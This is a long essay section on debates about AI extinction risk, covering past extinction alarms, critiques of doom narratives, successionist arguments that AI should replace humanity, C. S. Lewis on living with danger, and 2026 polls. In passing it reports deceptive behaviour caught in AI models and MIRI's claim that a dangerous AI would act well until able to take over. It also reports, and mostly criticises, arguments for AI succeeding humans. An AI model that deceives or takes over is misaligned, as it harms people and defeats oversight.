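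Extinction warnings may also fail to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced sustained public action. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's post, and their advice is about persuasion, so a campaigner who feared extinction could follow it and talk about jobs.

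### What past alarms can tell us

People have predicted the end of humanity before, and it has not happened. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024), Tyler Austin Harper, an environmental studies scholar who researches the history of these fears, describes a wave of them in the 1920s, after a world war and a pandemic. Winston Churchill wrote in his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that mankind now had the tools to exterminate itself. H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, both socialists, were just as gloomy.

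Some of the fear was about machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers wipe out humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, a biology professor named Makoto Nishimura took the idea so seriously that he set out to build benevolent robots to prevent such an outcome. Harper notes that machines didn't replace human life and labour then, or after the waves of enthusiasm for AI in the 1960s and 1980s. He calls such episodes "elite panics", which prominent people create and spread when social change threatens their position.

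The record of past extinction alarms is a misleading guide to whether the present one is false, because nobody would be left to record an alarm that came true. Suppose there had been five past alarms, and each time humanity had a one in two chance of dying out. Only one world in 32 would survive all five. Historians in that world would look back on five alarms that came to nothing, just as historians would in a world that had never been in danger.

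Survival can still count as evidence. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and they all miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he would still be sensible to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, a long run of survival may be some evidence that the earlier dangers were small. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give this reasoning, and it applies mainly to dangers people have already faced, which do not include superintelligence.

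The record of failed predictions is more useful for events that people would have survived to see, such as mass starvation or permanent mass unemployment. Harper says that experts stirred up fears of famine and a population explosion in the 1960s and 1970s, and that some earlier panics came from faulty or misread science. Such failures are a fair reason to distrust confident dates, including those for the arrival of superintelligence.

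But some of the people who worried in the 1920s were right that far more destructive weapons were coming. Churchill wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a whole block of buildings, and Haldane wrote about the destructive power inside the atom two decades before the first nuclear test. An alarm can also look false afterwards because people acted on it. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, and armies didn't use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War. The treaty may not have been the reason, but someone who simply counted failed prophecies would include this as a false alarm either way.

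Harper wants well-funded government programmes and international cooperation that take AI risk seriously, and he doesn't use the history to dismiss that risk. He rejects certainty of doom because someone who is sure that nothing can prevent a catastrophe feels no obligation to try.

### Whom the warnings serve

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a more political objection. In a 2024 paper they coined the name TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say these movements share the hope that technology will let humans or their successors overcome biology and spread through space. They trace this hope to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the race to build human-level AI. They think people who promise a machine utopia and people who warn of a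 machine apocalypse belong to the same tradition.

Yudkowsky began by trying to speed up the creation of superintelligence, and he told Sigal Samuel, the journalist who wrote *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, that it is still our species' only bet for eventually colonising the galaxies. Some of the alarmed intellectuals of the 1920s were eugenicists. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of a history of the subject, Harper (2021) argued that ideas about how to prevent human extinction have a dark past.

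In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. An executive who says this is advertising the product's power while asking for trust.

These criticisms help explain why some of the people who build AI are so preoccupied with extinction. They are also a good reason to examine what those people mean by a good future before adopting their priorities. But they don't settle whether training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended, which depends on how training works. They also don't affect Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which doesn't depend on space colonies.

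Motives matter more for people who can't judge the technical arguments and have to take someone's word for them. They should discount a warning from a company that profits by sounding powerful. But they should also notice that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the industry altogether. People who reject the warnings can have a stake too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who attack Yudkowsky and Soares's case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, work at the AI company Mechanize, and they report that its critics say its work will destroy the world. Anyone who discounted everyone with a stake would have very few people left to rely on.

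If Torres and Gebru are right, there may be more to fear, because most of us would not want humanity protected by people who would be content for machines to replace it.

### Two worldviews

Samuel, who trained in philosophy, is used to weighing arguments against counterarguments, but she found this strangely difficult with superintelligence and normal technology. She compares it to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once. She concludes that the two camps have different worldviews, each made up of assumptions, values, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions. Because these parts support one another, a faulty assumption can be hard to spot from outside.

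Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in their guide. Developers have already caught leading AI models being deceptive in some ways, and there are two defensible readings of this finding. Someone who expects superintelligence sees an early sign of a system that will bide its time, while Narayanan and Kapoor see a fault that engineers have found and can work on.

The worldviews also affect what counts as a test. Barnett and colleagues complain that the case for doom can't be tested. If a system's good behaviour today is just what MIRI would expect from a dangerous one, then good behaviour can never count for much against MIRI's view. The normal-technology view has a milder form of the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. They do make one prediction that could fail, that AI won't be meaningfully better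 than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But they discount experiments in which the person being persuaded gives up only something small, such as a £20 bonus, so they could still say the prediction stood if an AI system beat professional fundraisers at raising money for charity.

Still, Samuel's point has limits. A reader can combine parts of both worldviews, as Thompson does by accepting the economic half of the normal-technology view and rejecting the half about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is hard to find a middle ground between the worldviews, but that this combination is coherent, since the two halves rest on different arguments. Some of the assumptions can also be checked. Both sides think recursive self-improvement would make superintelligence more likely, even if they disagree about how much, and researchers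 can study how much of AI research AI systems can do. To find indicators that both sides would accept, Narayanan and Kapoor have been working with people who expect superintelligence soon.

People who agree about every forecast could still disagree about values, which are harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks everyone may die without such limits could find it strange to insist on that principle.

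## The view that AI successors would be acceptable or better

Some people think machines may well replace humanity and don't think that would be terrible. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, succeed humanity. Successionists care a great deal about what comes after humanity, unlike people who believe human extinction would be good regardless of what followed.

### Who holds it, and in what form

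At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Philosophers use "speciesism", by analogy with racism, to mean an unjustified bias towards one's own species. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes Business Insider's report of the exchange. The story comes from people other than Page, so it is weak evidence of exactly what he believes.

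Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, thinks that AI will inevitably succeed humans and that people should be proud of it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, started a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He believes that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems, and wants people to help by developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them.

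In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium on this idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox in May 2026, in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. If AI could spread the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

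Samuel concludes that this is not a fringe view. She found adherents inside the leading companies, but one can't tell from an invitation-only event devoted to the idea how common they are. She had also agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so remarks by anyone else are hard to check. Even at that event, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish.

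Her list of powerful supporters also needs care, because some of them may simply like fast technological progress. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Either man could have done so without wanting AI to replace humans. Landymore's article is headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but its text makes only the weaker claim that some of these figures are "pretty okay with" such an outcome.

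Many people who talk this way want humans to change, not disappear. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives, better minds and eventually a way to upload those minds to computers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes the essay and argues that the merger he prefers would also end the species. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace humans, but Musk did not specify in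 that sentence what would happen to people.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides how many people reject replacement by AI but still want transformed humans to supplant the species. Humans would indeed be biologically extinct if everyone eventually became a digital mind, but people who choose to be uploaded, unlike people killed by a machine, decide what happens to them.

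Merging with AI may not be a stable alternative. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even when surgeons could have attached them. An implanted calculator is not much better than a handheld one, and a deeper merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. He also thinks the human part would soon be a burden. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. If other work goes the same way, merging with AI would help people keep up with it for only a short time.

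Other people would accept AI replacing humans in control, but not human extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a large AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He told her that this wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, reports that "handoverism" is a new word in Silicon Valley for the idea that humanity will, or should, hand over control gently and by choice.

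### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton gave his argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

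Sutton concludes that succession will happen, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. As he and Patel discuss it, this argument is a forecast, and he accepts that succession could turn out well or badly. He has a separate reason for welcoming it. In his history of the universe, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. People can have children without understanding how a mind works, but a designer who understands intelligence can improve it deliberately. He thinks we should be proud to begin this stage.

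The first and last steps of the forecast are the weakest. People can agree not to build something without agreeing on how the world should be run. The United States and the Soviet Union were Cold War rivals when both signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and producing such weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke it, so an agreement also needs a way to check that governments comply. And while humans dominate chimpanzees largely because humans are cleverer, the cleverest humans rarely govern countries. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to break the link between intelligence and power by keeping power away from capable systems. Sutton could reply that such arrangements will eventually fail, because they have to hold for as long as the technology exists. That is a serious point, but the failure may be centuries away, and a person deciding whether to have a child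 this decade needs to know roughly when it will happen.

Sutton's reason for pride also depends on people understanding what they have built. Developers mostly can't explain why today's AI systems do what they do, so if one of these systems took over, it would not be a product of design in his sense.

Even if the forecast were correct, that would not make succession good. Everyone will die, but people still go to the doctor and care a great deal whether they die at 40 or at 90. Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to know what the successors would be like. He said that future Nazis would be human, yet we would worry about handing power to them. Someone in Russia in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still asked what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted.

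Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls nations or atom bombs anyway. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change, and he warns against feeling entitled to a good future because humans were here first. He said people have much more control over their own goals and families and should work mainly on those. This is sensible advice for most people, but it is less suitable for the engineers and executives who decide what to build. The man Teslo met said superintelligence could no longer be stopped, but he was helping to build it. If enough people in his position believe this, their belief will help make it true.

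Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying elsewhere that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist". These statements are hard to reconcile. Succession isn't inevitable if people are free to refuse it. And if they should not resist even when it would end their existence, it is voluntary only for those who already agree.

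### Whether better lives would justify replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller has made a more careful case that doesn't depend on inevitability. His 2017 paper in *Bioethics*, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create beings whose lives are much better than ours.

He starts by assuming that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every way that matters morally, so that they can be conscious, fall in love, feel joy and write novels. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings. People age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution shaped them to survive, not to be happy, and a designer would have no reason to copy these traits.

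He then asks what we owe to future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to make ourselves slightly richer by causing global warming that does far greater harm to people in the future. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born. The people who suffer from the warming would therefore not have existed without the policy that caused it, and if their lives are worth living, it hasn't made them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because another policy would have led to a future with more well-being. Shiller argues that the same reason should then count in favour of choosing a future with much more well-being, provided we don't have to sacrifice too much for it.

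The last step of the argument is that the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial beings with better lives, and perhaps more of them. He concludes that the "good and decent thing" for humanity to do is to make way for them. He opposes force and suicide, and doesn't think anyone should be barred from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life, because wild animals suffer so much.

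Shiller considers the objection that imperfections give human life its depth. He replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if we had exactly the right amount of cancer and cruelty, and that designers could give artificial beings any imperfections that benefited them. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he expects repairing an evolved body to be harder than starting afresh, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If humans add valuable variety to the world, he argues, a few small communities of them would be enough to preserve it.

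His argument doesn't favour either humans or machines, so it is hard to dismiss as contempt for people. But it depends on whether the successors have good lives. If they felt nothing, replacing people with them would end all lives that matter, however imperfect those lives are now. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that erasing consciousness from the universe would be a loss, "maybe a total loss". He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would have to be conscious, but perhaps only a few kinds of information processing produce experience. In humans, consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them.

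Nobody yet has a reliable way to find out whether an AI feels anything. Shiller suggests that we judge artificial minds as we judge animals, by whether similar internal processes make them behave as we do. But today's language models learned from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so they would probably write convincingly about joy and grief even if they felt nothing. Their conversation is therefore poor evidence. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that we can never know whether we have created artificial minds. He replies that the moral question remains open because better science might one day remove the doubt, which is true but is also a reason to wait for that science.

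Even someone who accepts Shiller's whole moral argument should want to postpone replacing humans with machines until there is much better evidence about whether the machines would be conscious. Suppose that a future of machines would be three times as good as a human future if the machines were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. Replacement would then have a higher expected value than keeping humans if the chance of consciousness were above one in three. But people could also keep humans for now and decide later. Shiller hopes for a utopia that might last for ever, and a delay of a century would be a very small loss by comparison. If everyone were replaced by machines that turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

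Conscious successors could also have bad lives. Shiller assumes that designers can choose which traits to pass on, but MIRI argues that developers can't reliably give an AI system any particular goal. If that is right, they can't reliably make it kind or content either. Successionists who regard alignment as an unfair restraint on machines would therefore still need something like it to make the successor worthy. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate.

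He adds conditions of his own. He would be readier to accept AI successors if they were clearly separate individuals, and it isn't obvious whether millions of copies of one model would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Any system with a goal will probably study physics, because physics is useful, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and an AI ruthlessly optimised for some task might have no use for it. Shiller could answer that a different inner life might be just as good, though that would be even harder to judge from outside.

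His principle also applies only if present people would lose comparatively little from replacement. Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and giving them up would be a substantial sacrifice, even for people living comfortably with pleasant artificial company.

### Whether machines would be our children

Parents expect their children to outlive them, run the world after them and hold some values they find strange, and most don't consider this a tragedy. If AI systems are humanity's offspring, perhaps we should feel the same way about them. Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to call them our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified because they are not us. The roboticist Hans Moravec had called such machines "the children of our minds", as quoted in Truthdig.

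The comparison between AI systems and children has some force, because AI systems learned from what people wrote and may carry on human knowledge and projects. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such beings could give people's lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue in the universe after our deaths. But the argument doesn't require the artificial offspring to replace anyone, since they could live alongside human children.

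Human parents die because they grow old, and their children don't need them gone to flourish. In a violent takeover, the machines would kill people who could have gone on living. Even in a peaceful replacement, the children people have or hope to have would lose their place in the world along with their parents. An AI researcher may feel that a model is partly his child, but a bus driver with a son and a daughter had no part in making it. Asking her to make way for the model is very different from asking her to make way for her children.

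Patel also told Sutton that parents shouldn't plan a child's whole career but do try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm, and that developers could aim for the same with AI. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone can agree on. This is a weak reason for not trying, because parents don't need universal agreement to teach a child not to hit people. The comparison with children therefore gives AI developers more responsibility for how their systems turn out.

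Nobody has asked the people who would be replaced, and they probably could not all agree. If nine people in ten decided to have no children, while couples in the remaining tenth had three each and their descendants did the same, the population would fall by more than four-fifths as the older generations died, but then grow by half with every generation. Humans would die out only if almost everyone, generation after generation, chose not to have children. Shiller allows that people may have a right to choose natural children. If societies respected that right, and people could still afford to have them, his proposal would likely result in a smaller human population living beside machines.

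### What can be said for preferring humans

Musk reportedly answered Page by accepting the charge of being pro-human. One defense of his position is that people ordinarily think special ties give them reasons to protect some individuals first. A father who rescues his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's doesn't have to believe that she is worth more than the other girl. Belonging to the same species might be such a tie. But racists have also claimed a special tie to their own kind, so the tie can't justify just anything. It may justify refusing to give up one's place to a stranger, but not cruelty to the stranger. If AI systems turned out to be conscious, people would owe them more than they owe a tool.

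Alexander's reply doesn't depend on species. In Astral Codex Ten, he imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. He argues that resisting extermination isn't prejudice, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to not want English colonists to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and having a superior mind doesn't give anyone the right to violate them.

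This is a strong answer to anyone who would accept a violent takeover. It is much weaker against Shiller's slow decline in births, or a handover that people agree to. In those cases nobody has to lose their life or property by force, so anyone who still objects has to explain what would be wrong with a peaceful end.

Samuel replies in Vox that value is "always value to someone", not something assigned from a cosmic vantage point. When Faggella asks whether a more valuable species should succeed us, she asks to whom it would be more valuable, and adds that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reply to Verdon's faith in the direction of the universe and to Sutton's suggestion that we take the universe's point of view, because the universe has no preference about whether it contains intelligence. But it doesn't refute Shiller, whose argument doesn't depend on a cosmic point of view. On his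 assumptions, the artificial beings would be conscious, and their lives would be valuable to them. Samuel can say that this gives us no reason to prefer their existence to our own, but she needs a further argument to show that it gives us no reason to create them.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) wrote *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter on Church teaching), on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on the condition of workers in the industrial age. In a passage that Samuel quotes, Leo XIV says that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity, and that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

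In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because they are clever or useful. If human worth depended on abilities, a machine might have more of it than people do, and a baby or someone with advanced dementia would have little. A believer can say that a superintelligence would not outrank a single child. Someone who doesn't share the belief needs another reason for that conclusion, though many nonreligious people also think that a person's worth doesn't depend on their abilities.

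Samuel thinks the duty to remain human is too vague to guide the future, because humans have never stayed the same. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which made our jaws slightly smaller. She reads the pope's position as allowing technology to cure disease but not to augment the species, and asks for a new humanism to help people decide which changes to welcome. Her criticism is fair for brain implants and gene editing, where the line between curing and improving is often unclear. It has less force when AI would replace humans outright. The people whose jaws shrank were still people raising their own children, so a world run by machines after the last human died would not be a later stage of the same process.

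## The view that it deserves some weight but should not govern daily life

Someone can want humanity to survive, believe that AI might end it, and still give the danger only a small part of their attention. They might vote for a candidate who promises to regulate AI companies, or give money to a research group, and otherwise live as they would have anyway. On this view, the danger is real enough for society to act on, but most people have no reason to reorganise their lives. Surveys suggest that most people hold something close to this position. There are arguments for it, although it can look like a failure to take one's own beliefs seriously.

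### Lewis on the atomic bomb

In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1948) considered how people should live now that the atomic bomb existed. He told them to live as they would have when the plague came to London almost every year, or as they already did with cancer and motor accidents. He argued that everyone was already going to die, many of them unpleasantly, and that the bomb only added one more way of dying early. If it came, he thought people should be "doing sensible and human things", such as working, listening to music and bathing the children.

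Much of this applies to AI. Dread doesn't reduce the danger, and it spoils time a person could have enjoyed. Bathing a child is worth doing tonight whatever happens in ten years. Most of Lewis's other examples are also worth doing for their own sake on the day, but much of the value of a long degree or a pension comes later. His list therefore doesn't show that those are worth having under any threat.

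His comparison with older dangers also depends on how large the new one is. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the average person has a nearly 8 percent chance of dying in the next ten years. A 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in that time would raise this risk by about an eighth, and Lewis could fairly say that people who live with the larger risk can live with the smaller one. If the chance were 50 percent, AI would be a greater danger to the average person than all other causes of death combined, and the comparison with motor accidents would no longer hold.

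Lewis expected readers to object that they were worried about the bomb destroying civilisation, not about their own deaths. He replied that civilisation would end anyway, because physicists expected the universe to run down. He compared nature to a sinking ship. Passengers who knew it was sinking would still care if the boiler was about to explode, but they would be less desperate than passengers who expected to arrive somewhere.

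This reply is much weaker. When someone posted Lewis's essay online for people worried about AI, a reader objected that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner is an important difference. The reader is right, because extinction this century would cut short the lives of people now alive, which the death of the Sun will not do.

Lewis had a religious reason for his calm. He believed that people are spirits who come from outside nature, and that they should "never put survival first", not even the survival of the species. He thought survival was worth having only by honourable and merciful means. Someone without his faith can still accept this as a limit on what people may do to prevent extinction. The same limit counts against building a dangerous machine on the grounds that a rival might build it first. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*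 (2026), a science teacher in Utah makes a similar complaint about competition with China. She doesn't understand why Americans can't be "more humane about it" instead of saying that they must do whatever China does.

### Whether the advice fits people who can affect the danger

Lewis was writing for people who could do almost nothing about the bomb. His advice suits Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who told the same reporters that he could do nothing to control AI. If he is right, worrying about it every night would spoil his evenings without making anyone safer.

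The advice suits an engineer at an AI company much less well. Lewis lists "working" among the sensible human things to do, but the engineer's work may be adding to the danger, so carrying on as usual is also a choice about the danger. Voters are somewhere in between. A single vote almost never decides anything, but governments respond to what many voters want, and they would have less reason to act if everyone reasoned as Theusch does.

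Lewis also writes as though paying attention to a danger meant dreading it. A driver puts on a seat belt in a few seconds and then thinks about something else. Someone could similarly spend one evening a month on the dangers of AI, perhaps writing to a representative, without letting the subject take over the other evenings.

Even the calculations that favour a large effort would leave most of daily life unchanged. Charles Jones's baseline of 15.8 percent of GDP would leave more than four-fifths of the economy for everything else. Most people in such a society would do their part by paying taxes. A nurse who looked after her patients while her taxes paid for safety research would not be inconsistent. But this defence holds only if somebody is doing the research and governments are paying for it.

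### How likely extinction would have to be

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how ordinary people weigh the danger. The 2,147 participants came from online panels in the United States and China and answered between July 2022 and March 2024. The questions were about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics.

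In the first American study, which had 185 participants, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 percent. But the median participant said the chance would have to be 30 percent before preventing extinction became the highest priority of governments and society. Among 143 participants in China, the median estimate was 15 percent and the median threshold was 40 percent. These groups were small. Two later American groups gave lower thresholds of 20 and 22 percent, still far above the first study's 5 percent estimate.

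The participants didn't think the danger was hopeless or trivial. In the first American study, 92 percent said that humanity could reduce it at least slightly. The median participant thought the world should spend 11 percent of its income on this, compared with the 2 percent they believed it was spending. The 11 percent figure is rough, since few people can picture that share of global income, but it is in the same range as the results of Jones's model, which covers only AI. Many people who don't rank extinction first may therefore still want to spend a great deal on preventing it.

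In another study, 251 Americans ranked eight issues. On average, they put extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked some participants how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. They hoped this would show people how much more was at stake in extinction. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when these participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, they gave extinction no more priority than the other participants did.

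In the last experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in applying expected value to the risks a society faces. One example was a volcano that probably won't erupt but is still worth preparing for. The lesson didn't change the threshold or the priority people gave to extinction, but it lowered their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction to 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among untrained participants.

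The researchers' suggestion that people's priorities are relatively fixed may be too strong. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction over addressing present problems, the untrained group in this experiment averaged −0.68, while the comparison group in the experiment about the city had averaged +0.54 only two months earlier. The participants were different people, but they had also answered different questions beforehand, and those questions may have affected answers more than either attempt at persuasion did.

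### What could justify such a high threshold

A threshold of 30 percent seems surprisingly high given the argument that even a 1 percent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. The phrase "the very highest priority" may partly explain it, since only one problem can come first. A person can want a large effort against several dangers without putting any of them ahead of healthcare.

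A high threshold can also make sense if spending does little to reduce the danger. Suppose a sum of money could either save 100,000 lives in hospitals or reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 24,000. If the risk is 5 percent, spending the money on extinction would save about 17,000 lives in expectation, so the hospitals should get it. At 30 percent, the two uses would be equally good. But two-thirds of participants in the last experiment leaned towards thinking that society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk, which sounds like more than one part in 24,000. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask how large a reduction people had in mind.

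People may also distrust their own estimates, with some reason. If a short lesson about volcanoes can more than halve the typical answer, 5 percent is too unreliable an estimate to justify reorganising a government. Or they may feel they owe more to people who are ill or poor now. That is a good reason to keep funding hospitals, but it only partly supports the threshold, because extinction would kill those people too.

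If the threshold is mistaken, the harm could be enormous. A 29 percent chance of extinction means 2.3 billion expected deaths, yet the rule would still put some other issue first. The rule also assumes that people would notice the danger passing 30 percent while they could still act, and with AI they might not. If MIRI is right that a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to take over, estimates of the risk could stay low until it was too late. This would matter less if governments made a serious effort against dangers that ranked second or sixth, as the participants seem to have wanted.

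### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Coleman and colleagues finished their surveys more than two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction in the news. In the weeks after he resigned, several pollsters asked Americans about AI in particular.

The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent believed AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico added the three groups together and reported that 63 percent "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Only 37 percent chose one of the two stronger answers.

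YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent were likewise more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The poll also found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

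The increase from Quinnipiac's figure of 54 percent in May 2023 does not necessarily mean that fear has risen sharply, because the earlier question was different. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that the 2023 poll asked whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, and that 31 percent chose help. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm could choose "help" in the first poll and still be somewhat concerned in the second.

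YouGov's series is better for following opinion over time because YouGov repeatedly asks the same question, how concerned people are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, YouGov found 43 percent among 1,989 adults. The figure was down to 36 percent in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, before YouGov (2025) found it rising again.

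The recent rise in concern has been very uneven across political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while among conservatives it went from 45 percent to 44. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows a similar split on a broader question. The share of liberal Democrats who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in June 2026, while the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Pew asked in June, before Coxon's warning, so the warning can't explain the split.

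Liberals and conservatives have watched the same technology develop, so evidence about it is unlikely to be the only reason their views moved in such different directions. Party politics probably explains some of the split, since President Trump favours fast development. But some polls show little sign of a split. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

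### Why concern is weak evidence of priority

People can tell a pollster they are concerned about everything on a list without giving anything up. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about the effects of technology, 41 percent of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but 84 percent were concerned about misinformation and 83 percent about privacy. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

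The clearest evidence comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction included it. "Don't care" is an unfair description of the rest, who may have been short of money or ill, and Coxon's resignation may have changed some minds since then. Still, the poll shows that one can infer little about people's priorities from what they think is likely.

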